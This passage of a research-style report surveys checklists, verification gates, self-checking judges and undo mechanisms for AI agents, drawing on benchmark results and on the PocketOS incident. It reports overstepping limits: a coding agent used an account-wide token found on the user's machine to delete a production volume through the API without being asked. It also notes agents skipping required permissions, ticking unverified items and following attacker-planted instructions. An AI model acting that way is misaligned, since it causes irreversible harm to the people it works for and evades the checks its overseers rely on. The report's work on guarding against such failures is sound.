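| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.5% | 68.4% | 68.0% | 66.0% |

All eight agents improved on the telecom tasks. Opus 5.5, a recent and strong model, still benefited, though it gained less than Opus 4.6 because it had fewer failures to prevent. The airline results were mixed, and with only 50 tasks, each one changes the score by two points. The airline test also ran without the hand-off checklist, which the researchers turned off after finding that it would have flagged 26% of the transfers in conversations where the agent had otherwise solved the task.

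The telecom gain disappeared when a different model simulated the customer. With gpt-oss-120b in place of GPT-4.1, pass^3 changed by −1.8 points (confidence interval −7.9 to 4.4). The researchers had also revised the checklist after reviewing earlier results, and had used 74 of the 114 telecom tasks to decide which items to drop. The checklist may therefore fit one simulated customer and one set of tasks particularly well.

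The check also wasn't very selective. In 609 recorded attempts to hand off a customer, it flagged 319 of the 533 necessary fixes that the agent hadn't done, but it also flagged 193 of 245 fixes that the task didn't need. An unnecessary troubleshooting step doesn't inconvenience a simulated customer, but a real customer might hang up.

In the airline tasks, most of the improvement seems to have come from the code. With GPT-4.1 as the agent and one run per task, the success rate was 50% without JevAct and 72% with it. The code alone raised it to 68%, and Kev's questions alone raised it to 57%. In a separate set of 260 airline calls, Kev flagged 32 of the 101 wrong ones and only 2 of the 159 correct ones.

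The written questions also limit what the judge can catch. Of those 101 wrong calls, 42 didn't fail any of the questions, because the questions covered the airline's policy and not the customer's particular request. For example, an agent can book a flight that the policy allows but that goes to the wrong city.

### Whether a model can check itself

Asking a model to check its own work is the easiest check to add, but the model may miss the same mistakes when checking as it did when acting. *SWE-VERIFIER* (Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking on 500 programming tasks. At every step the agent proposed three actions, and the same model then chose the best one. With MiniMax-M2.7, the share of solved tasks went from 75.5% to 75.3%, and the cost rose to 3.35 times the original. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the share went from 72.6% to 72.7%, and the cost rose to 3.99 times the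 original. The total cost rose even though the agents took fewer steps, because each step cost much more.

That experiment is only indirect evidence on checklists, because its agents chose between alternatives and didn't check an action against a rule. The comparison in *SOTERIA* is more direct evidence. One of the rival methods had a model judge each proposed action. The judge was apparently the agent's own model, since He and colleagues gave every method the same underlying model. With the judge, the number of broken rules in the airline tasks fell from 93 to 82 across four models, though Claude Opus 4.6 broke 11 rules either way.

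Self-checking looks better in *Think Before You Act*, where the judge had specific questions to answer. With GPT-4.1 as the agent, the average success rate on the airline tasks rose from 53.3% to 67.3% when GPT-4.1 judged its own actions, and to 72.0% when Claude Haiku 4.5 judged them. With Haiku as the agent, success rose from 55.3% to 65.3% when Haiku judged its own actions, and to 66.0% when GPT-4.1 judged them. A separate judge was slightly better in both cases, but the differences could easily be due to chance. The code also ran in all these tests, so the gains don't show how much either model's own checking contributed.

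The same paper reports a test of whether a second look helps even when the reason for it is arbitrary. In a placebo version, JevAct sent back every write action once, whether or not anything was wrong. The placebo raised GPT-4.1's pass^3 only from 26% to 28%, while the full check raised it to 40%. For gpt-oss-120b, the placebo and the full check both raised pass^3 from 32% to 42%. Apparently, some agents catch their own errors when they have to propose an action again, while others need to be told what the error is.

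Using a different model to check an action doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent. *Think Before You Act* cites Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), who found that a judge similar to Kev made many of the same errors as ordinary language models. Code that compares two dates is more likely to be independent, because it reaches its answer in a different way.

### A checklist for each action

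Zou and colleagues also trained a small model to do the checking. Their system, SWE-Verifier, scores the action that the agent proposes. The agent carries out the action if the score is high and proposes alternatives if it is low. In the most elaborate version, the small model writes a short checklist for each proposed action and scores the action against it. The agent then carries out the action with the highest score.

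This version compared alternatives at fewer than 4% of the steps. It raised MiniMax's success rate from 75.5% to 77.2% at 1.09 times the cost, and DeepSeek's from 72.6% to 74.3% at 1.13 times the cost. The researchers counted the small model as free because it ran on their own computers.

The gains are small compared with the variation between runs, which was 1.4 points for MiniMax without any checks. The contribution of the checklists is even less certain. A version that gave only a score, without writing a checklist, reached 76.9% with MiniMax and 73.2% with DeepSeek, so the checklists may have added 0.3 to 1.1 points, or nothing.

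The timing of the check may matter more. In a preliminary test, MiniMax solved 76.6% of the tasks when it judged its own proposals only in the closing phase of each task, which was about 4% of the steps. It solved 76.0% when it judged them at every step and 75.0% when it judged them at every fifth step. Each figure comes from a single run, so the results are a reason to test checks at the end of a task, but they don't yet show that checks work best there.

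When the MiniMax agent was told that a judge would choose between its proposals, and was instructed to make them varied, its success rate fell to about 70%. It moved through the early stages of the work differently, apparently because producing alternatives interfered with investigating the fault. This seems different from the way people may relax when they expect somebody to check their work.

### Cost, delay and wrongly blocked work

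The experiments used different tasks and models, so the figures in the table aren't a ranking.

| Check | Added cost | Added delay | Effect on correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althoubi's command check | No model calls | 2.55 milliseconds per command | Flagged 10.0% of valid commands, or none with the first two steps alone |
| Althoubi's cautious editing tool | No model calls | One search of the file | Failed to apply about 49% of single edits to altered files |
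| Procedure in the prompt, SOPBench | A longer prompt | 0.9 seconds per task | Completed permitted tasks fell from 91% to 64% |
| Model judging each call, SOPBench | One model call per action | 1.3 seconds per task | Completed permitted tasks fell from 91% to 24% |
| ContrAgent | No model calls | 0.14 seconds per task | Flagged under 1% of safe runs for most models, 4.5% at worst |
| Soteria, with Opus 4.6 | 2.5 times the cost on airline tasks, less than half on file tasks | A new plan at each turn of a conversation | Completed file tasks fell from 13 to 8, though only 5 of the 13 had followed the rules |
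| JevAct, airline tasks | Under $0.002 per task for the judge | About 2.7 seconds of processor time per check | Judge flagged 2 of 159 correct write actions |
| SWE-Verifier | 1.09 to 1.13 times the cost | About the same number of steps | Replaces actions instead of blocking them |
| Same model choosing at every step | 3.35 to 3.99 times the cost | Fewer steps, with more work in each | Replaces actions instead of blocking them |

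All of these delays are short compared with waiting for a person to approve an action. Fixed code and formal rules are fast enough to run on every action. Model judges are slower and cost more, which is a good reason to save them for write actions and for when an agent is about to stop.

The table doesn't include the work of writing the rules. He et al. spent a few hours on each benchmark, mostly reading the policy and checking what the model produced. JevAct's compiler wrote its own code, but the first version wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct airline actions. After the model reviewed examples of its flags and repaired the code, that fell to 1.4%. A company that installs the first version without testing it on past cases could block about one in nine correct actions.

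## The arguments for and against checklists for AI agents

The argument for giving AI agents checklists has three premises:

1. Agents leave out required steps.
2. A check before an action catches many of these omissions.
3. The check costs little compared with an error that nobody can undo.

If all three premises are true, developers should require checks before any action that can do lasting harm. This holds even if agents omit steps for different reasons than people do. A check that blocks a refund until the approval is in the record works whether the agent lost track, took a shortcut or misread its instructions. But the premises are about agents, so trials in hospitals and cockpits can't establish them.

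### How well the premises hold

Good evidence shows that agents omit steps. In the MANTRA benchmark, most failures came from calls that agents never made, and in other tests stronger models also acted without required permissions. In 2026, the Korean company AnnaSoft proposed a checklist that an agent completes before every action. Its proposal, *If unsure, ask. Never guess*, argues that such errors instead occur because people give incomplete instructions and agents fill the gaps by guessing. If so, the missing step is often a question to the user, which a list of required tool calls won't reveal.

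Whether a check catches omissions depends on where it is placed. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) tested a gate that blocked every write action until the agent had logged a successful verification. With the gate, none of 467 write actions came before verification, compared with 4.3% without it. Another version divided the work into phases and limited what the agent could do in each. In that version, 4.4% of writes were unverified, no better than without a gate, and the agent completed only 20.0% of tasks, compared with 46.2% for the unrestricted agent.

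The successful gate left task success at 49.0%, statistically indistinguishable from 46.2%. People or agents can complete more of the required steps without measurably improving the outcome, as happened in the Indian birth facilities. A company may still need the verification, for example because a regulator requires it.

Althoubi defends the premise about cost. If a check refuses a correct action, the agent can try again, but if it lets a wrong one through, the damage may be permanent. The argument can be put as a condition. A check pays for itself when

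**b × r × D > c + f × w**

- b is the share of actions that are harmful, and r is the share of those that the check catches.
- D is the average damage from a harmful action.
- c is the cost of running the check once.
- f is the share of correct actions that the check blocks, and w is the cost of each wrong block.

Suppose that one in 10,000 of an agent's write actions is harmful and nearly all the rest are correct, which is a reasonable assumption for a competent agent. A check catches 80% of the harmful actions, costs one cent to run, and wrongly blocks 2% of correct actions at a cost of 50 cents each. The total cost is about two cents per action, so the check is worthwhile if a harmful action does more than $250 of damage on average ($0.02 ÷ (0.0001 × 0.8)). Losing a customer database costs far more than that, and a bad edit to a test file costs far less.

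Whether a check is worthwhile depends heavily on the cost of wrongly blocked work. If each wrong block costs $50, perhaps because a customer gives up, the average damage has to exceed about $12,600 for the check to be worthwhile. Retrying also can't fix some refusals, since a refused payment may miss its deadline. The usual reply is to block only actions that are hard to reverse and give a warning for the rest.

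*Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use* (2026) takes the opposite view and checks reversible actions too, arguing that an undo may not exist when the agent needs it and that a skilled person wouldn't carry out a step on an obviously wrong screen. This is sensible where checks take little time or compute and are rarely wrong. If a check often blocks good work, Althoubi's more selective approach does better under the formula.

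### Advantages of a software check

People get used to a check and stop looking, like the pilots who answered checklist items without glancing at the instruments. Fixed code compares the same two values in the same way however many times it runs. It can also run before every write action, whereas having a second nurse check every action would be far too expensive. A model used as a judge doesn't become less reliable with repetition either, but it can make the same mistake every time.

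Checking every action matters because circumstances change. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, warns against checking an agent's permissions only when the system starts. An attacker who later takes over part of the system can exploit the old approval.

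The timing of a check also matters. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of methods for checking agents, notes that reviewing a finished run is useful for audits but can't prevent harm during the run. Checking a complete plan or each action can prevent it, though checking the plan requires the agent to settle it in advance.

Finally, a software check can record what the agent proposed, which condition failed and what happened next. Schabert and Peters argue that strong models don't need step-by-step instructions to be accurate, but that the organisation using them still needs a record of which steps took place.

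### Ticks without evidence and shared blind spots

An agent can tick an item it has not verified, just as operating-room staff can. The remedy is to require evidence instead of a tick. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) includes the instructions for a checking agent that works this way. The agent must gather evidence on each item on its list before judging it, mainly by running code that reads the state of the system. The software blocks any attempt to change something.

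Microsoft's *Only believe what you can validate* (2026), a post on its developer blog, makes a similar point about human reviewers. An expert asked to read 2,500 words and say whether they are correct tends to answer "looks good to me". Asking the expert to confirm or correct each business rule takes the same time, according to the post, and produces a result that someone can act on.

A judge can have evidence and still reach the wrong conclusion. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined mistakes by leading models that were checking other agents' work against a list of requirements. Some models accepted partial evidence as proof that the agent had done everything, a habit that leads a judge to miss omissions. Others added requirements that weren't on the list, which leads to false alarms.

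Another objection is that a checker built on the same model as the agent shares its blind spots. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing, apparently produced by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by the same model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Using a different model wasn't enough by itself, since a small, cheap reviewer scored no higher than the original model. The mixed pair wasn't significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so Song can't tell whether the gain came from combining different models or from using a better one.

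Different models may also fail in similar ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. When two models on one leaderboard were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, according to Song's summary of that research. But in the study of requirements, where three leading models checked other agents' work, their errors overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

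These figures are consistent, because two models can be wrong about mostly different items and still tend to give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. A checker's value depends on how often it catches the agent's errors, so the low overlap is encouraging. But that overlap was measured between checkers, and the overlap between an agent and its checker may be higher.

Using a different model as the checker won't help if both models lack the same information. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) describes a judge that flagged an answer once it was also given three passages of text. A developer who wants an independent check should therefore consider what information the checker receives as well as which model it uses.

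### New situations and faulty procedures

Fixed lists suit routine work. In an unfamiliar situation, the important item may not be on the list, and several listed items may not apply. One solution is to write a new list for each situation. Zou and colleagues trained a small model to do this for each action an agent proposes. Its instructions are to include reasons to reject the action and not to reward the action merely for matching its own plan.

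This is a good answer in principle, but the measured benefit of those checklists was small and may have been zero. A model that doesn't understand a situation may also write a poor list for it. AnnaSoft's more cautious rule is that the agent asks the user or waits when an item is unknown. This works whenever the agent recognises that a situation is unfamiliar, but fails when the agent mistakes a guess for a fact. It can also generate so many questions that people start answering without thinking.

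A strict procedure can also make its own errors harder to notice. Schabert and Peters make this argument, citing de Treville, Antonakis and Edelson (2005) for the claim that strict checklists improve consistency but leave workers less able to catch errors in the checklist. *Can standard operating procedures be motivating?*, the paper they cite, is mainly about how required procedures affect workers' motivation and creativity. It suggests that the effect depends on whether the documentation is accurate and whether employees helped to develop it. The paper is therefore indirect support at best for a claim about AI agents, which have no motivation in the ordinary sense.

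The better evidence is the warehouse job that Schabert and Peters excluded, in which following the steps made an agent repeat a faulty tool's mistakes. But they also found that a step-by-step record can expose a bad procedure. In early runs of a customer-service job, agents that received one step at a time did 14 points worse than agents with the whole text. The records showed that the procedure had agents consider escalating a complaint before considering whether it was already resolved. Changing the order reduced the gap to 4 points. Giving agents one step at a time makes an error consistent and therefore easier to find, provided that somebody compares the results with the right answers.

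### False assurance and better models

A passed check can make people less careful about what it doesn't cover. An agent's user could easily take "all checks passed" as a sign that everything is ready, as the Detroit crew did with the silent horn.

One safeguard is to state exactly what a check establishes. *Prefix Executability* (2026) describes a checklist that software applies to an agent's plan before the first action. The software rejects plans that call a tool that doesn't exist, use information before collecting it or skip a required authorisation. The paper states that passing these checks doesn't prove the plan is the best one or replace a test of the result. Microsoft recommends writing down what each check "actually" proves, and notes that some basic checks prove almost nothing. Such statements help the people who design the system, but it is less clear that they help a busy user,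 who may see only a green mark.

Better models may need fewer checks. DeepSeek V4 Pro completed every purchasing project without a checklist or gate once the brief contained a clear rule. If harmful actions become ten times rarer in the earlier example, the damage needed to justify the check rises from $250 to $2,500. Many checks on minor actions would then cost more than they save, and developers should remove them.

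A gate in front of a live database would still be worthwhile at that level. Claude Opus 5 also broke procedural rules in many of the long patient cases it completed, so the problem persists in recent models. Companies will probably give better models more access, and the remaining errors could then do more damage.

### Deleting a storage volume

The deletion of a storage volume shows how these arguments apply to one action. A volume works like a disk that a hosting company rents out, and it may hold a customer's entire database. This is what the coding agent deleted at PocketOS, the car-rental software company. A short checklist for the action could look like this:

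| Item | What settles it | If the answer is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Did the user ask for this volume to be deleted? | A judgement, based on the conversation | Ask the user |
| 2. Is the volume unused by any live service? | A record: the host's list of volumes and services | Treat it as live and block the deletion |
| 3. Is there a recent backup elsewhere, and has someone restored from it? | A record: the backup and restore logs | Block the deletion until there is one |
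| 4. Will this command leave time to undo the deletion? | A record: the host's documentation for the command | Treat the deletion as permanent |
| 5. Can the business do without this data? | A person who is responsible for the data | Keep the volume until that person answers |

Items 2 and 3 should come first because code can settle them quickly. If either fails, there is no need to interrupt anyone with item 5. AnnaSoft's proposal includes the principle "Unknown does not mean safe." Accordingly, an unknown answer always keeps the volume in place, since keeping an unneeded volume costs only some rent.

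Item 1 looks easy to answer, but an agent can interpret it in a way that permits what it already plans to do. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the hosting company Railway's account of the PocketOS case, Abdelwahab says that nobody told the agent to delete a database and that it decided deletion was a reasonable step towards fixing something else. The same agent could well have answered yes if asked whether the task required the deletion. The system in *Think Before You Act* puts a similar question to a separate judge, but the system objects only when the judge is almost sure that the answer is no. That threshold may suit routine changes to a booking, but it is too lenient for a deletion that could close a business.

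Item 4 has to refer to the exact command. Railway's customers had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on its website, but a deletion through its API, the interface that programs use, took effect at once. In the support thread *Postgress volume lost*, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted through the API on 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions made on the website. An agent that relied on Railway's general description of its volumes could have ticked item 4 wrongly.

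The check also has to cover the route the agent uses to act. The PocketOS agent found an access token on the user's machine and sent its command straight to Railway's API. A check attached to a "delete volume" tool would not have run, because the agent didn't use such a tool. The check would have had to inspect every command that left the machine, or Railway would have had to run it itself.

### Permissions, backups and undo

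Narrower permissions or a delay could have protected PocketOS without a checklist. Railway already offered tokens limited to one project, or to one environment within a project, such as a test copy, but the agent found a token that covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that Railway had not made it obvious which kind of token to choose.

Railway then changed the API so that deletions made through it could also be undone for 48 hours, and announced the change on 1 May in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). According to Abdelwahab, Railway recovered the database, PocketOS has all its data back, and the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. By the host's own account, then, the loss was much smaller than early reports suggested.

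Delaying deletion has minor drawbacks. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, a Railway customer, meirelon, deleted a volume, saw that it was still there, assumed the command had failed, and kept repeating it. An agent could make the same mistake, so the reply to the command should show that the deletion is pending and when it will take effect.

An undo is also hard to guarantee. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for fully restoring an earlier state: somebody must have a complete record of that state, the agent or its user must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A sent e-mail fails the last condition even if the sender deletes it from the server.

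Undoing an agent's edit can appear to succeed and still do new damage. In one set of experiments, an agent edited a file, and then someone else edited another paragraph. Restoring the copy saved before the agent's edit removed that edit but also erased the other person's work in all four test files. A tool that merged the changes preserved the other person's work. When both edits were on the same line, the tool left the decision to a person.

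*Parallax* (2026) describes "reversible execution", which mainly means saving a copy before a destructive action. It acknowledges that this can't recall a message or undo a change in another company's system, and recommends that a person approve those actions. *POLAR* (2026) describes a system that works out the recovery steps in advance and shows them to whoever has to approve the action, so that person can see whether recovery is possible. Such features are uncommon. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that run for long periods, found that rollback was the rarest of the capabilities it examined, especially for outside effects such as payments.

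When an agent deletes a volume, narrow permissions and a delay probably protect more than the checklist does, since they work even if the agent skips every item. But they can't always replace the checklist, because an agent whose job is to remove old volumes needs permission to delete volumes and can still choose the wrong one. Permissions also can't make an agent carry out a step it has omitted, and a backup is of little use if it expires before anyone discovers the error. Items 3 and 4 on the checklist are there to confirm that these protections exist.

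### What published guidance recommends

Guidance for developers mostly combines these measures. The table compares five examples.

| Source | Main advice | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| AWS's *Predictable task execution* | Give each agent the fewest permissions it needs, and match human oversight to risk and reversibility | No test of effect |
| Microsoft | Write down who performs each check, what it proves and what result it produces | The writer's work with customers; no test of effect |
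| Australian Signals Directorate | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, and never give them unrestricted access | Invented scenarios that illustrate the risks |
| Abdelwahab | Make destructive actions slow and reversible, and limit tokens to the task | One incident; no test of effect |
| *If unsure, ask. Never guess* | Ask or wait whenever an item is unknown | Worked examples |

The six agencies' guidance is the strictest, because an organisation that followed it wouldn't give an agent access to a live database. The news site Doolpa reports in *CISA, NSA and Five Eyes Allies Release First Joint Agentic AI Security* (2026) that the guidance also recommends human approval before irreversible operations such as deleting data.

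Technical standards help somewhat in deciding which actions those are. The November 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting agents to tools, includes labels that mark a tool as read-only or destructive. Under the standard, developers should not trust these labels unless they trust their source. Waghmare and Sufi compared the labels with their own ratings of 481 tools and found differences for 118. Their ratings were drafts, however, and Sufi, who reviewed a sample of them with AI assistance, agreed with only about half. People evidently find it hard to decide how reversible an action is.

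Some of the advice, such as limiting what a token can access, doesn't need a trial, because a token that can't reach the live volume can't be used to delete it. Advice on human approval does need one, because its effect depends on how people behave. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a dangerous command.

AWS warns that requiring approval for everything creates a bottleneck, and recommends letting low-risk actions run, reporting some others, and asking for approval for the rest. Waghmare and Sufi partly tested this idea by applying several policies to recordings of 1,209 ordinary agent runs and counting how often each would have asked for approval. Asking before every write action would have led to 1,895 requests, compared with 1,904 under their own policy, which is based mainly on whether an action can be reversed.

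Asking only about the most severe actions reduced the number to 1,087. But in recordings where an attacker had planted instructions for the agent, the agent would have stopped to ask before only 9 of the 29 harmful actions that the researchers could trace, compared with 18 if it had asked before every write. The recordings all came from one older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and nobody was there to approve or refuse anything. On this evidence, sorting actions by reversibility may help people ask better questions, but won't necessarily reduce the number of questions.
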